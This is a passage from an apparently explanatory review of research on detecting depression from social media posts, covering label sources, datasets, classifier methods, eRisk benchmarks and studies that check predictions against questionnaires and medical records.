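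Forum membership can capture people who have symptoms but no diagnosis, whom a search for disclosed diagnoses would miss. It leaves out people who don't seek support online, and it wrongly includes relatives, former patients and people who came to give advice. A classifier can also learn what people discuss in r/depression without learning which of them are depressed. Connections between accounts are even weaker evidence. In one Twitter dataset, researchers labelled users "depressed" for retweeting accounts about depression.

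Researchers can reduce these errors by labelling the posts separately. *Detect Depression from Social Networks with Sentiment Knowledge Sharing* (2023) used posts from depression communities on the Chinese platform Weibo. Its dataset has 10,348 posts classed as depressed and 7,562 as not depressed.

### People reading posts

Annotators can label posts from any source, including posts that don't state a diagnosis. They may be psychologists, computer scientists or paid crowdworkers. Their labels suit post-level detection better than user-level detection, because annotators can't see what the user kept private.

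Expert annotation takes a lot of time. For *ReDSM5* (2025), a licensed psychologist marked Reddit posts sentence by sentence for the nine DSM-5 symptoms. The researchers want a larger dataset but think professionals should keep doing the annotation. For *CNSocialDepress* (Xu, Lan and colleagues, 2025), four researchers with expertise in psychology read 44,178 posts by 233 Weibo users. They marked an average of about 79 depression-related passages for each user they judged depressed and 10 for each of the others, so people without the label normally write some such passages too.

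The users came from SWDD, an existing Weibo dataset. The annotators did not see the original labels, and they disagreed with some of them. It is hard to say whose labels were better, because the team revised its guidelines during annotation and so reported no agreement score.

Other teams keep only the clear cases. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Natural Language Processing for Depression Prediction on Sina Weibo*, searched for depression-related posts, collected the users' other posts and included a user only if three annotators agreed. The annotators accepted a stated diagnosis, but also considered mentions of medication or suicidal thoughts. Requiring agreement removes some mistakes but also excludes the users who are hardest to judge, so a classifier will score better on this dataset than it would on all users.

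All these labels are circular, because annotators judge from the posts and the classifier then predicts their judgement from the same posts. If people with depression write cheerful posts, both the annotators and the classifier will label them "not depressed", and the classifier's answer will be scored as correct.

### Label errors in SWDD

Labels can contain many errors even when they record only whether someone has disclosed a diagnosis. SWDD has 3,711 users labelled "depressed", and a separate marker records whether each of them reported their own depression. In *WPG-MoE*, Li, Tian and colleagues (2026) screened for markers that seemed to conflict with the posts and reviewed those users by hand.

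The team found that 399 of the 2,277 users marked as not having disclosed (17.5%) had done so, including one who had posted about receiving a diagnosis two days earlier. It also corrected the labels of 16 of the 1,434 users marked as having disclosed (1.1%), whose remaining posts contained no words about depression, anxiety, medication or treatment. Both rates could be too low, because the team reviewed only users picked out by its screening, and its search for the second kind of error was deliberately conservative.

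These corrections matter when testing whether a detector can find depressed people who haven't disclosed a diagnosis. Before the audit, more than one in six of the users available for this test had disclosed one, which would make the task look easier than it is. The corrections did not change whether anyone was labelled "depressed" or "not depressed".

### Questionnaires and medical records

Questionnaire labels require volunteers willing to answer the questions and share their posts. *Examining the Role of Mood Patterns in Predicting Self-Reported Depressive symptoms* (2020) used data from a project in which 180,000 Facebook users had consented to research. Only 1,047 of them, fewer than 1%, had completed the CES-D depression questionnaire.

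Volunteers can differ from other users, for example in how much they worry about privacy. Some also rush through the questions, so several teams remove people who finish too fast or fail attention checks. Studies also use different cut-offs. The Facebook study used a CES-D score of 22, but Di Cara and colleagues found that other researchers had used 30, so a person who scores 27 would count as depressed under the first cut-off but not the second. The time periods may not match either, since the CES-D asks about the past week while a posting history may cover years.

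Medical records come closer to a diagnosis, but only one of the 75 studies that Chancellor and De Choudhury reviewed used diagnostic codes from patients' records. Harrigian and Dredze explain that clinical measures are expensive to collect and that privacy policies often prevent institutions from sharing them. Other teams therefore can't easily check the results or train their own models on the data. Records also miss depressed people who never sought care. A study that treats everyone without a recorded diagnosis as healthy wrongly places these people in the comparison group.

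### How much data there is, and who can still get it

Proxy labels take little effort to produce, so datasets that use them can be large, but the amount of data per person and the balance between the two groups vary widely. The table gives figures for five datasets, including versions that Li and colleagues used in 2026. One dataset is from eRisk, a series of research competitions on detecting risks early from people's posts.

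| Dataset | Depressed users | Comparison users | Share depressed | Average posts per user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSDD (Reddit) | 9,210 | 107,274 | 8% | 969 |
| SWDD (Weibo) | 3,711 | 19,526 | 16% | 173 depressed, 172 comparison |
| 2017 Twitter dataset | 1,218 | 1,273 | 49% | 161 depressed, 550 comparison |
| eRisk25 (Reddit) | 102 | 807 | 11% | 690 depressed, 432 comparison |
| Zhang and colleagues (Weibo) | 1,600 | 1,600 | 50% | 165 |

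An even split gives a classifier plenty of examples of both groups, but far less than half of the general population is depressed, so precision would be lower in real use. In the 2017 Twitter dataset, comparison users also have more than three times as many posts as depressed users. A model given the length of each user's history could rely on that difference instead of on what the person wrote.

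Researchers collected much of this data when access was easier. Of the studies that Tang and colleagues reviewed, 52.2% used data from Twitter and 29.9% used data from Reddit. Facebook and Instagram had already closed their data services to researchers, which made Twitter more attractive. In 2023, Twitter, now called X, ended free access to its data service, and Reddit began charging for large-scale use. Reddit also restricted Pushshift, the public archive that Yates and colleagues had used to build RSDD.

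Reusing old datasets saves researchers from having to collect new data. Li and colleagues trained and tested their 2026 detector on the 2017 Twitter dataset, and Xu and colleagues relabelled users from SWDD. Reuse makes it easier to compare methods, but it also carries old labelling errors and old slang into new models.

Following the same users over time is harder still. Even before the 2023 changes, Harrigian and Dredze could match newer tweets to only 172 of the 872 original comparison users, but to 444 of the 477 who had disclosed depression. Many of the missing accounts had probably disappeared or rarely tweeted, but the researchers could not fully explain why the two groups differed so much.

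## How classifiers work and how they score on benchmarks

Most text classifiers represent a post as a list of numbers. In the final step, they multiply each number by a weight learned from labelled examples, add up the results and convert the total into a probability. Older and newer classifiers differ mainly in how they produce the numbers.

### From word counts to a probability

In the simplest version, each number is the count of one word in the post. Words like "the" would then outweigh rarer words, so researchers usually multiply each count by a measure of the word's rarity, a method called TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency). A common measure is ln(N ÷ n), where N is the number of posts in the training data and n is the number that contain the word. A word that appears in every post scores ln(1), which is 0.

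Logistic regression then combines the weighted counts:

z = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z))

Here x₁ is the weighted count of the first word, w₁ is its learned weight, and b is a constant. The second line turns z, which can be any number, into a probability p between 0 and 1.

The invented post from earlier reads, "Awake at 4 again, third night running. Too tired to care about anything." In this example, the classifier learned from 10,000 posts, and only four of the words in this post have a nonzero weight, to keep the sum short.

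| Word | Training posts containing it | Rarity | Learned weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| awake | 200 | 3.91 | 0.3 | 1.17 |
| tired | 500 | 3.00 | 0.5 | 1.50 |
| anything | 1,000 | 2.30 | 0.2 | 0.46 |
| night | 1,000 | 2.30 | −0.1 | −0.23 |

The contributions add up to 2.90. If b is −2.50, then z is 0.40 and p is 0.60. The program flags the post if the threshold is 0.5, but not if it is 0.7.

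Training sets the weights by repeating this calculation on labelled posts. If this post were labelled "depressed", the probability of 0.60 would be 0.40 too low, and training would raise the weights of all four words slightly, the rarest word's most. If it were labelled "not depressed", the probability would be 0.60 too high, and training would lower the weights by a larger amount because the error would be larger.

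Such a classifier has weights that anyone can inspect, but it ignores word order. Another invented post, "Night shift, wide awake and not tired at all. Ask me anything!", contains the same four words and would also score 0.60. Researchers can add pairs of words such as "not tired" to the list, but this helps only with pairs that appear often enough in the training data.

### What transformers add

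A transformer is a neural network that represents each word with numbers that depend on the words around it. It splits a post into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and looks up a starting list of numbers for each one. Several layers then update each token's list by mixing in the other tokens' lists, using weights calculated from the tokens themselves. After a few layers, "tired" in "not tired at all" has different numbers from "tired" in "too tired to care". The classifier can then treat the two posts differently, although it may still get some negations and jokes wrong.

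Transformers such as BERT first learn by predicting hidden words in large amounts of unlabelled text. To classify posts, researchers can leave the transformer unchanged and train only a final classifier, such as logistic regression, on its output. They can also fine-tune the transformer, which means adjusting its weights using labelled posts.

*Cognitive-Linguistic Indicators of Depression in Online Communities* (Van Steen, 2026) compared the older and newer approaches on 1,937 Reddit posts, about half of them from depression-related forums. A classifier using TF-IDF reached a macro-F1 of 0.80, while one using DistilBERT, a small transformer, reached 0.94. Macro-F1 is the average of each class's F1 score.

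The gap probably exaggerates what the transformer contributed. The AUCs were much closer, at 0.958 and 0.981, so the older method ranked posts almost as well. The older method caught 98% of the depression posts, but its precision was only 74%, and a higher threshold might have given a better balance. The newer classifier also had a different final step and extra inputs, such as the density of "I"-words. Van Steen did not test the transformer without those inputs.

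The difference is smaller across the wider set of studies that Tang and colleagues reviewed. After adjustment for the task, platform, label source and other factors, deep-learning models, which include transformers, were about five percentage points more accurate than traditional ones. Traditional methods such as logistic regression still made up 63% of the systems.

Transformers also have a length limit. DistilBERT accepts at most 512 tokens, and Van Steen found that 12% of the depression posts were longer, compared with 4% of the others. The program cut off the end of the longer posts, so it lost more text from the people it was meant to find.

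### From single posts to a judgement about a user

User-level detection has to combine many posts, and the simplest way is to average them. *Snugi-AI-v2 @ eRisk 2026 Task 2* (Chiu, 2026) describes a detector that runs each post through MentalRoBERTa, a transformer with extra training on 13.6 million sentences from mental health forums on Reddit. MentalRoBERTa outputs 768 numbers per post, and the detector keeps a running average of each. It appends two numbers based on how many posts and words the user has written so far. A small neural network turns all 770 into a probability, which the program updates as new posts arrive.

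A second small network uses changes in that probability to determine whether to raise an alarm. The program raises one only after three positive results in a row, so that a single emotional post doesn't trigger it. This learned rule made little difference in the official test. The main version, which used the rule, and a version with a fixed threshold of 0.5 both had an F1 of 0.72.

In Chiu's training data, depressed users had typically written about 2.6 times as much as comparison users at any given point, so the word count may be a shortcut, like the number of posts in the 2017 Twitter dataset.

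Averaging can also obscure a few worrying posts among hundreds on other subjects. Li and colleagues' detector therefore selects posts first, comparing each one with sample statements of the PHQ-9 symptoms and keeping roughly the closest eighth. Five small networks then process the evidence in different ways. For example, one focuses on explicit disclosures and another on symptoms that recur over a period. The detector weights the five outputs differently for each user.

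But selecting posts can also make detection worse. When Chiu kept only posts that resembled symptoms from the BDI-II questionnaire, the detector's error score doubled. The filter removed subtler posts by some depressed users, and it made people who wrote sympathetically about depression look more depressed.

*Explainable Detection of Depression Status Shifts from User Digital Traces* (2026), by Belcastro, Gervino and colleagues, describes a way to follow a person's state over time. A classifier first estimates the probability that each post shows no, moderate or severe depression. The program multiplies these probabilities by 0, 1 and 2 and adds the results, so a post with probabilities of 20%, 50% and 30% scores 1.1. It then averages the scores for each day, smooths the daily averages and marks the points where the trend changes. Finally, a large language model writes a report on each period,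 which can read well even if the scores behind it are wrong.

### Prompting and fine-tuning language models

A large language model can also classify posts from instructions and a few examples, without training on thousands of labelled posts. In *Depression subtype classification from social media posts*, AlSaad, Alshakhs and Thomas (2026) compared this approach with fine-tuning. They used 14,983 tweets, each labelled as one of five types of depression (postpartum, major, bipolar, psychotic or atypical) or as no depression.

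Their prompt contained an instruction, six lettered options, one example tweet for each option and the tweet to classify. The program read the model's probability for each letter, repeated this with five versions of the prompt and took a majority vote. For comparison, the team fine-tuned nine smaller transformers with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a low-compute method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed.

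The best fine-tuned model reached a macro-F1 of 0.957, compared with 0.765 for the best prompted models. All the prompted models were small by current standards, with 2 to 8 billion parameters, so we can't infer from this comparison how the leading chatbots of 2026 would do.

A score of 0.957 is suspiciously high, because even experienced clinicians, who can question the patient, can find these types hard to tell apart. The most likely explanation is that some words in the tweets give away the type. The prompted version of Llama, an open language model, was given only one example of each type, yet it correctly identified 99.0% of the postpartum depression tweets and 98.7% of the psychotic depression tweets. Mentions of childbirth or hallucinations would be enough to identify them, as AlSaad and colleagues acknowledge.

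Giveaway words may also explain the scores on the harder types. Llama classified 49% of the tweets labelled "atypical" as bipolar, and fine-tuning removed most of these errors. But bipolar depression differs from the other types because the person has also had episodes of mania or its milder form, hypomania, and a single tweet about feeling low rarely reveals that history. The fine-tuned models had probably learned which phrases went with which label in this dataset. According to AlSaad and colleagues, an earlier project by the dataset's creator took its labels from word lists. If these labels did too, a model could score well by learning the words on those lists.

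The dataset has no user IDs either. The team made sure that no identical tweets appeared in both the training and test sets, but it could not do the same for different tweets by the same person.

Scores are lower for classifying whole users. One of the strongest recent detectors, by Li and colleagues, builds on a language model with about 2 billion parameters. Its F1 was 0.75 on the Chinese dataset SWDD, 0.76 on the 2017 Twitter dataset and 0.74 on data from eRisk, and it beat seven other methods on all three. Its AUCs were between 0.93 and 0.95. A plain classifier on the same language model had F1 scores of 0.66 to 0.69, so much of the detector's success came from how it combined posts. The eRisk result is less certain because that test set had only 92 users, about 10 of them depressed.

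Li and colleagues also had annotators sort 360 depressed users by the kind of evidence in their posts, then tested six simpler detectors on those users. The detectors did best on users who had disclosed a diagnosis or whose symptoms recurred over time, and worse on users with only a few scattered signs.

### eRisk: raising the alarm early

Most benchmarks give the classifier a user's whole history at once. The eRisk competitions, which began in 2017, come closer to live monitoring. Parapar, Perez and colleagues (2025), in *Overview of eRisk at CLEF 2025*, describe how the test worked that year:

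1. A server released one Reddit discussion for each user, starting with the oldest and including other people's comments.
2. The detector decided whether to raise an alarm about each user.
3. An alarm was final. If there was none, the detector could decide again after the next discussion.

The organisers score the decisions with F1, which takes no account of timing, and with ERDE (Early Risk Detection Error), which does. ERDE is the average cost per user, so lower is better. In the version that Chiu gives, missing a depressed user costs 1 and a false alarm costs 0.1296, so one miss costs almost as much as eight false alarms. Leaving a comparison user unflagged costs nothing. A correct alarm costs

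1 − 1 ÷ (1 + e^(k − 50))

where k is the number of discussions the detector had read. The cost is 0.007 after 45 discussions, 0.5 after 50 and 0.993 after 55. An alarm after 45 discussions is therefore nearly free, while one after 55 is nearly as bad as none at all. It is hard to think of a clinical reason for such a sudden jump, and the organisers themselves complain that the penalty rises too quickly and that ERDE is hard to interpret.

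They also report a latency-weighted F1, which lowers the score more gradually. It multiplies F1 by a speed factor based on the median number of discussions read before a correct alarm. The factor is 0.97 for a median of 8 and 0.63 for a median of 100.

The table shows some of the results, with one version of a team's detector in each row. The sensitivities for 2026 are calculated from the precision and F1 that Chiu lists.

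| Year | Team | Precision | Sensitivity | F1 | ERDE | Median discussions before a correct alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | HIT-SCIR | 0.77 | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.03 | 8 |
| 2025 | ELiRF-UPV | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.04 | 7 |
| 2025 | DS-GT | 0.11 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 2 |
| 2026 | HUGETIME | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.05 | 9 |
| 2026 | UNED-GELP | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.06 | 4 |
| 2026 | DeepCare | 0.95 | 0.57 | 0.71 | 0.09 | 5 |

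Only 102 of the 909 users in the 2025 test were depressed, and DS-GT flagged almost every user. A detector that flagged no one would have had an ERDE of 102 ÷ 909, or 0.11, so even a useless detector can have a low ERDE. Six of the 12 teams had a best F1 of 0.40 or less. One difficulty was that the training data contained only the users' own posts, while the test included whole conversations.

In 2026, the training data included conversations too. The test had 523 users, and the ten teams that processed all 500 rounds had best F1 scores between 0.71 and 0.83. The users differed between the two years, so the slightly lower top score doesn't mean detectors got worse. DeepCare and HUGETIME balanced false alarms and missed cases in opposite ways. DeepCare's flags were almost always right, but it missed more than four in ten depressed users.

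"Early" here means early in the posting history, which may have little to do with the start of an illness. In the 2025 data, a depressed user's history covered more than four and a half years on average, and a single label applied to the whole period. An alarm after eight discussions counts as correct even if the person wasn't depressed when writing any of them.

Chiu also examined errors on 179 users held out from training. Nine comparison users received probabilities above 0.97 after six or seven discussions. They wrote sympathetically about depression, in some cases about their own past episodes. Three depressed users never scored above 0.30, even after hundreds of discussions. Adding the other participants' comments seemed to reduce false alarms. In the official test, it raised precision from 0.71 to 0.80 with little change in sensitivity.

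### Whether the evidence matches the symptoms

A classifier's flag is easier to check if it comes with the sentences that led to it. From 2023 to 2025, eRisk tested part of this by asking teams to find sentences relevant to each of the 21 symptoms in the BDI-II. In 2025, teams searched 17.5 million sentences by 9,000 Reddit users and ranked up to 1,000 per symptom. A relevant sentence had to contain information about the writer's own state, but the writer didn't need to have the symptom, so "I feel quite happy lately" counted as relevant to sadness.

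Three annotators judged the top results. When two votes out of three were enough, an average of 88% of the top ten sentences from the best entry, by the team INESC-ID, were relevant. When all three had to agree, the figure was 51%. For crying, at least two annotators accepted 359 sentences, but all three accepted only 143. People therefore often disagree about what counts as evidence, which limits how well any program can score. The 2026 task list on CLEF's *eRisk* page replaces the depression symptoms with those of ADHD, so there is no newer depression result from this task.

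In *From Relevant Posts to Attributable Spans*, Manduru and Domeniconi (2026) tested whether a large language model could find such evidence in a user's full history. They told the model to pick out the shortest first-person passage that expressed a symptom and to ignore advice, quotations and other people's experiences. The program then discarded any passage that did not appear word for word in the post, which removed invented quotations.

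The model found 68% of the posts in which annotators had marked symptoms. Its precision, the share of selected posts that were marked, was only 17%, compared with 9–10% for earlier search methods. The true precision could be higher, because the annotators may have missed symptoms in some posts.

Some of the mistakes were plain misreadings. The model took "they get really violent" as evidence of the user's own agitation, but the user was writing about children at a clinic where they worked. It also linked "Punished for our sins", from a discussion of theology, to feelings of being punished. Manduru and Domeniconi added a second step in which the model checks whether the passages describe the user. If the model finds no passage for a symptom, the main version of their system leaves that question blank instead of treating the symptom as absent.

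In another eRisk task, detectors interview people simulated by language models, then estimate their overall severity (BDI-II score) and main symptoms. *DS@GT ARC at eRisk 2026* (2026) describes a version of one detector that estimated scores better but identified symptoms less well, because it overemphasized physical ones. The scoring is generous, since an estimate that is 10 points off on the 63-point scale still earns (63 − 10) ÷ 63, or 0.84.

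Even a well-chosen quotation doesn't prove that the passage caused the flag. A language model can produce a plausible justification for an answer that depended on something else, such as the length of the post. Tang and colleagues found that only three of 67 studies used any method for explaining a model's output.

### The pooled results

Tang and colleagues also combined scores from different studies. For work published from 2022 to 2024, they estimated an overall correlation of r = 0.80 between predictions and labels (95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.85). The averages for particular tasks were very different:

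| Task | Average r | Share of variation (r²) |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no for a post | 0.75 | 56% |
| Yes or no for a user | 0.53 | 28% |
| Severity in a user | 0.25 | 6% |

All three task averages are below 0.80, so the overall figure of 0.80 can't be an average of them. It seems to include only the best system from each study, while the task averages probably include weaker ones. The 0.80 is better read as what researchers report for their best systems, mostly on single posts. Most labels were also proxies, which tend to make scores look better.

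Few studies of yes-or-no classifiers report r, so Tang and colleagues calculated it from the AUC or from sensitivity and specificity. But r also depends on the share of people or posts labelled "depressed", so a study with evenly split data can get a higher r without a better classifier. If scores follow a bell curve in each group, an AUC of 0.87 corresponds to an r of 0.62 when half are labelled depressed and 0.54 when a fifth are.

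Only 27.4% of the systems had enough published detail for the conversion, such as a full table of correct and incorrect predictions. The rest may have performed better or worse. The average r was 0.16 higher for systems from 2024 than for those from 2022 and 2023, but the difference shrank when the team added studies from early 2025.

The paper's reference list also contains mistakes. For example, one source cited for tests of depression detectors across platforms is a genomics paper about identifying cell types. The depression paper's summaries of other research are therefore unreliable, and only the team's own coding and estimates are worth using. Even these are rough, but the drop from 0.75 for posts to 0.25 for severity is probably too large to come from the conversions alone.

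## Studies that check predictions against questionnaires and medical records

Most benchmark labels come from what users wrote, so a high score mainly means that a classifier agrees with a human reader or a stated diagnosis. Fewer researchers have compared predictions with questionnaires that users completed or medical records that users agreed to share. Scores in these studies are usually lower, and in one of the larger studies they were close to chance.

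### The first studies, 2013 to 2018

De Choudhury and colleagues published the best-known early study, *Predicting depression via social media*, in 2013. They recruited crowdworkers who completed the CES-D questionnaire and shared their Twitter accounts. They analyzed posts from 476 people, who averaged about 4,500 posts each over a year. Their classifier was a support vector machine, which computes the boundary that best separates two groups.

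In *Machine learning of language use on Twitter reveals weak and non-specific predictions* (2022), Kelley, Ní Mhaonaigh and colleagues compared their results with those of De Choudhury and colleagues. They give the earlier study's accuracy as 68% and its sensitivity as 58%, so it missed about four in ten of the depressed users. They also think its testing method may have inflated these scores. De Choudhury and colleagues used cross-validation, which means training on most of the users, testing on the rest and rotating until every user has been in the test group. If researchers also use those users to choose between versions of a model, the score can be too high.

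In a similar study in Japan, *Recognizing depression from Twitter activity*, Tsugawa and colleagues (2015) used an online questionnaire to label participants for depression. Their predictions were 69% accurate, a figure that Phiri, Makowa and colleagues (2025) cite in *Text-Based Depression Prediction on Social Media Using Machine Learning*. Using more than about two months of tweets did not improve the estimates.

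For *Facebook language predicts depression in medical records*, Eichstaedt and colleagues (2018) recruited 683 patients at an urban emergency department who agreed to share their medical records and Facebook posts. The records of 114 patients contained a diagnosis of depression. The classifier used words and topics from posts written before the first recorded diagnosis, so it couldn't rely on people talking about being diagnosed. Its best AUC was 0.72, just above the 0.70 that is considered the threshold for "sufficient" discrimination, according to *Natural Language Response Formats for Assessing Depression and Worry*.

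### A larger test on Twitter

Kelley and colleagues recruited 1,450 people for their own study, nearly all through Clickworker, a site for small online tasks. Most were paid €2.50. The study excluded 99 people who failed an attention check and 345 who had fewer than five days of tweets or tweeted mostly in languages other than English. The remaining 1,006 had written a median of 6,432 words.

Each participant completed the Zung depression scale and eight other questionnaires, which covered anxiety, social anxiety, obsessive-compulsive symptoms, eating disorders, alcohol use, apathy, impulsivity and schizotypy (unusual beliefs and perceptions that resemble mild symptoms of schizophrenia). The team ran a year of each person's tweets, retweets and likes through the word-counting program LIWC. They then trained an elastic net on 70% of the participants to predict the depression score, and kept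 the other 30% for a single final test. An elastic net is a form of linear regression that shrinks the weights of less useful inputs, often to zero.

In that test, the correlation between predicted and actual depression scores was 0.16, so the model explained 2.5% of the variation. Age and gender alone explained 3.9%, and adding the word counts from a year of Twitter activity raised that to only 4.5%.

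The team also tried two kinds of yes-or-no classifier, and the best accuracy was 59%, so the result isn't just due to a poor choice of model. Simulations showed that the sample was large enough to detect a correlation twice as strong.

### Depression or distress in general

The team then tested the same model, still trained only on depression scores, against the other questionnaires.

| Questionnaire | Share of variation explained |
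|---|---|
| Generalised anxiety | 4.1% |
| Schizotypy | 3.5% |
| Depression | 2.5% |
| Social anxiety | 2.5% |
| Eating disorders | 1.1% |
| Obsessive-compulsive symptoms | 1.1% |
| Apathy | 0.8% |
| Alcohol use | −1.2% |

A negative figure means that the predictions were worse than giving everyone the average score. The figure for impulsivity was negative too.

The model predicted anxiety and schizotypy slightly better than depression, the condition it was trained on. A different sample might reverse some of these differences, but the model was clearly relying on behavior that is not unique to depressed people.

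Individual signs were also not specific to depression. People who used more negative emotion words tended to score higher on most of the questionnaires. People who tweeted more at night tended to score higher on depression, but night-time tweeting was most strongly linked to impulsivity. When the team trained a separate model for each condition, the anxiety model used "I"-words in all 100 runs, while the depression model used them in about two-thirds.

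Part of the reason is that these conditions often occur together. Kelley and colleagues cite an estimate that someone with major depression is 8.2 times more likely than someone without it to have generalised anxiety disorder. Researchers test most classifiers only on depressed users and users with no known condition, so a model that detects any kind of distress can do well. In practice, such a model would also flag many people with anxiety, who might need different help.

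### The same users with two different labels

Kelley and colleagues also gave their participants a second label, counting as depressed anyone who had posted a word beginning with "depress" at least once during the year. This label applied to 44% of participants. The team deleted all of a participant's tweets from any day on which they had used such a word, so that the classifier couldn't look for it. They then trained a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, to predict each label.

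| Label | Accuracy | AUC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword in tweets | 83.6% | 0.83 | 76.9% | 88.9% |
| Questionnaire | 57% | 0.57 | 52% | 63% |

The questionnaire row shows the results for the 476 participants who wrote the most. The results for all 1,006 were not meaningfully different, with an accuracy of 58% and an AUC of 0.56. The people, the inputs and the type of classifier were otherwise the same, so changing the label was enough to make a weak detector look good.

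Only half of the participants who had used the keyword scored above the questionnaire's cut-off for depression. That is hardly more than in the sample as a whole, since the published accuracy, sensitivity and specificity imply that about 45% of all participants did. For every 100 participants, the numbers would be roughly these:

| | Above the cut-off | Below the cut-off | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
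| Used the keyword | 22 | 22 | 44 |
| Did not use it | 23 | 33 | 56 |
| Total | 45 | 55 | 100 |

People who used the keyword had a 50% chance of scoring above the cut-off, compared with 41% for the others. Even a classifier that predicted keyword use perfectly would therefore correctly identify whether someone was depressed in only 55 cases out of 100, the same as a classifier that flagged nobody.

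The high score is circular because the researchers defined depression by something people posted, and the classifier predicted it from other things the same people posted. Deleting the tweets with the keyword doesn't fix this, because people who tweet about depression tend to write differently on other days too. They may be more open about their feelings, and they may tweet more, which gives them more chances to use the keyword at least once. A classifier can score well by learning any of these habits, without learning who is depressed.

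This keyword label was cruder than most proxies, since a single complaint about depressing weather was enough for a user to receive it. Statements of diagnosis that someone has checked should agree better with a questionnaire, so the gap is probably smaller for datasets like RSDD. The gap is unlikely to disappear, because people who disclose a diagnosis differ from those who keep it private.

In *Language-Based Detection of Depression with Machine Learning*, Fisher, Jaffe and colleagues left out studies that relied only on social media text, partly because many of them used the same material to define depression and to predict it. They calculated a pooled AUC of 0.79 for other kinds of text, such as interviews and answers to open questions.

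### Testing proxy labels on patients

A more direct way to test a proxy is to train a classifier on it and then try the classifier on people with a clinical diagnosis. Ernala, Birnbaum and colleagues (2019), in *Methodological Gaps in Predicting Mental Health States from Social Media*, did this for schizophrenia. Their results don't carry over directly to depression, but they tested the same kinds of proxy that depression researchers use. They trained three classifiers on Twitter users:

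- 861 followers of an organisation that supports people with schizophrenia and their caregivers
- 412 people who had disclosed a schizophrenia diagnosis
- 153 people whose disclosures two clinicians had judged to be genuine

Each group had its own comparison users. A fourth classifier was trained using a dataset of 88 clinically diagnosed patients and 55 comparison users.

The self-disclosure classifier had an AUC of 0.80 on self-disclosure data but only 0.38 on data from patients. The classifier trained on patient data reached 0.82. Of the three proxies, disclosures checked by clinicians worked best on patients, and following the support organisation worked worst.

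An AUC below 0.5 means that the classifier tended to rank patients below comparison users, but the test had only 29 people, too few to distinguish 0.38 from guessing. The patients also averaged about 112,000 posts each, compared with about 4,200 for the people who had disclosed a diagnosis. The study combined data from Twitter and Facebook, while all three proxy groups came from Twitter. Some of the drop may therefore be due to the larger amount of text or the different platform rather than the labels. The comparison by Kelley and colleagues is clearer evidence about the effect of labels because it kept the users the same.

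### The gap across 36 studies

Phiri and colleagues conducted a meta-analysis of 36 studies published from 2013 to 2023. They converted each result to a correlation r and compared studies that used a recognised measure of depression with studies that relied on users' own statements or an unexplained method.

| Group | Studies | Pooled r |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised measure | 16 | 0.47 |
| No recognised measure | 20 | 0.72 |
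| Private platform, such as Facebook | 5 | 0.37 |
| Public platform, such as Twitter | 28 | 0.67 |

If half the users are depressed and scores follow a bell curve in each group, an r of 0.47 corresponds to an AUC of about 0.78, and an r of 0.72 to about 0.93. Many people would consider an AUC of 0.93 good enough to use, but not 0.78.

The way studies label users could explain part of the difference between platforms, which is surprising because people might be expected to say more in private. Researchers usually need users' permission to collect private posts, and when they ask for it they can also ask users to fill in a questionnaire. On public platforms, they can collect thousands of stated diagnoses without contacting anyone. Phiri and colleagues suggest that the lower cost of using public data may be why so many studies lacked a recognised measure.

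They analysed platform and label separately, so their results can't show how much each one matters. We can make a rough estimate by assuming that all five private-platform studies used a recognised measure. The other 11 studies that used one would then have to average about 0.52 to bring the group's average to 0.47. Among studies with a recognised measure, the gap between private and public platforms would be 0.15 rather than 0.31. Labels might therefore account for about half of the gap, and the rest could come from differences in how people write or from chance, since there are only five private-platform studies.

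Even the 0.47 may be too high. The group with a recognised measure included studies that used the DSM, and a researcher can apply DSM criteria to posts without assessing the person who wrote them. Phiri and colleagues also excluded 90 studies that did not report enough information, and they took the best-performing model where a study compared several. Kelley and colleagues' study, which found an r of 0.16, isn't among the 36. The results also varied so much that neither average is a good guide to what a new study would find.

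### Whether better data would help

One possible defence of the classifiers is that questionnaires are also wrong when people answer carelessly or play down how they feel. Tieleman, Bell and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning LLMs for Passive Depression Severity Estimation from AI Mental Health Dialogue*, studied users of Ash, an AI mental health app, who had completed the PHQ-9 and then talked to the app. A language model classified 10.1% of the conversations as directly contradicting the user's score. Another sign of careless answering was that 7.1% of users had given the same answer to every question.

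Random errors like these lower correlations by a predictable amount. The observed correlation equals the correlation with an error-free score multiplied by the square root of the questionnaire's reliability (the share of the variation in scores that isn't random error). Correcting for a reliability of 0.8 would raise Kelley and colleagues' correlation from 0.16 to 0.18. The reliability would have to be about 0.10 to reduce a true correlation of 0.50 to 0.16, and nobody would use a questionnaire that unreliable. Careless answers can therefore explain only a small part of the weak result.

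Timing might matter more, since the tweets covered the whole year before the questionnaire and a few bad weeks could have little effect on the average. Kelley and Gillan (2022), in *Using language in social media posts to study the network dynamics*, examined this in 286 Twitter users who gave the dates of their depressive episodes over the past year. The users' average rates of nine kinds of words, including negative emotion words and "I"-words, did not differ significantly between episodes and the rest of the year. However, how closely the different kinds of words rose and fell together did change. People may have misremembered the dates, but the result suggests that choosing a shorter period would do little to improve a model based on average word counts.

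Having more text per person helps a little. In the quarter of Kelley and colleagues' participants with the most data, the model explained 4.3% of the variation. Requiring a minimum number of words had an erratic effect, and the model explained about 0% at 200 words, 4.4% at 400 and 3.4% at 500. De Choudhury and colleagues had much more data per person, which may partly explain their better result. But a method that works only for heavy users would leave out most people, since about 10% of Twitter users write 80% of the tweets.

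Twitter may also be a poor source. Tieleman and colleagues list several studies that compared posts on other platforms with questionnaires. The correlation was 0.39 for white Facebook users in one study and 0.36 in another Facebook study, which had only 120 participants. An Instagram study had an AUC of 0.63, or 0.73 when the researchers added comments from followers. These results are better than Kelley and colleagues', but a correlation of 0.39 still leaves 85% of the variation unexplained.

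The most serious objection is that LIWC ignores context, and a model that uses context might detect much more in the same tweets.

### What newer language models have shown

*Text-Based Depression Estimation Using Machine Learning With Standard Labels* (2026), a meta-analysis by Zhang, Zhang and Zhang, included only studies with PHQ-9 scores or clinicians' diagnoses. Models that represented the meaning of words in context or by their similarity to other words had a pooled r of 0.74, compared with 0.51 for models that used older features such as word counts.

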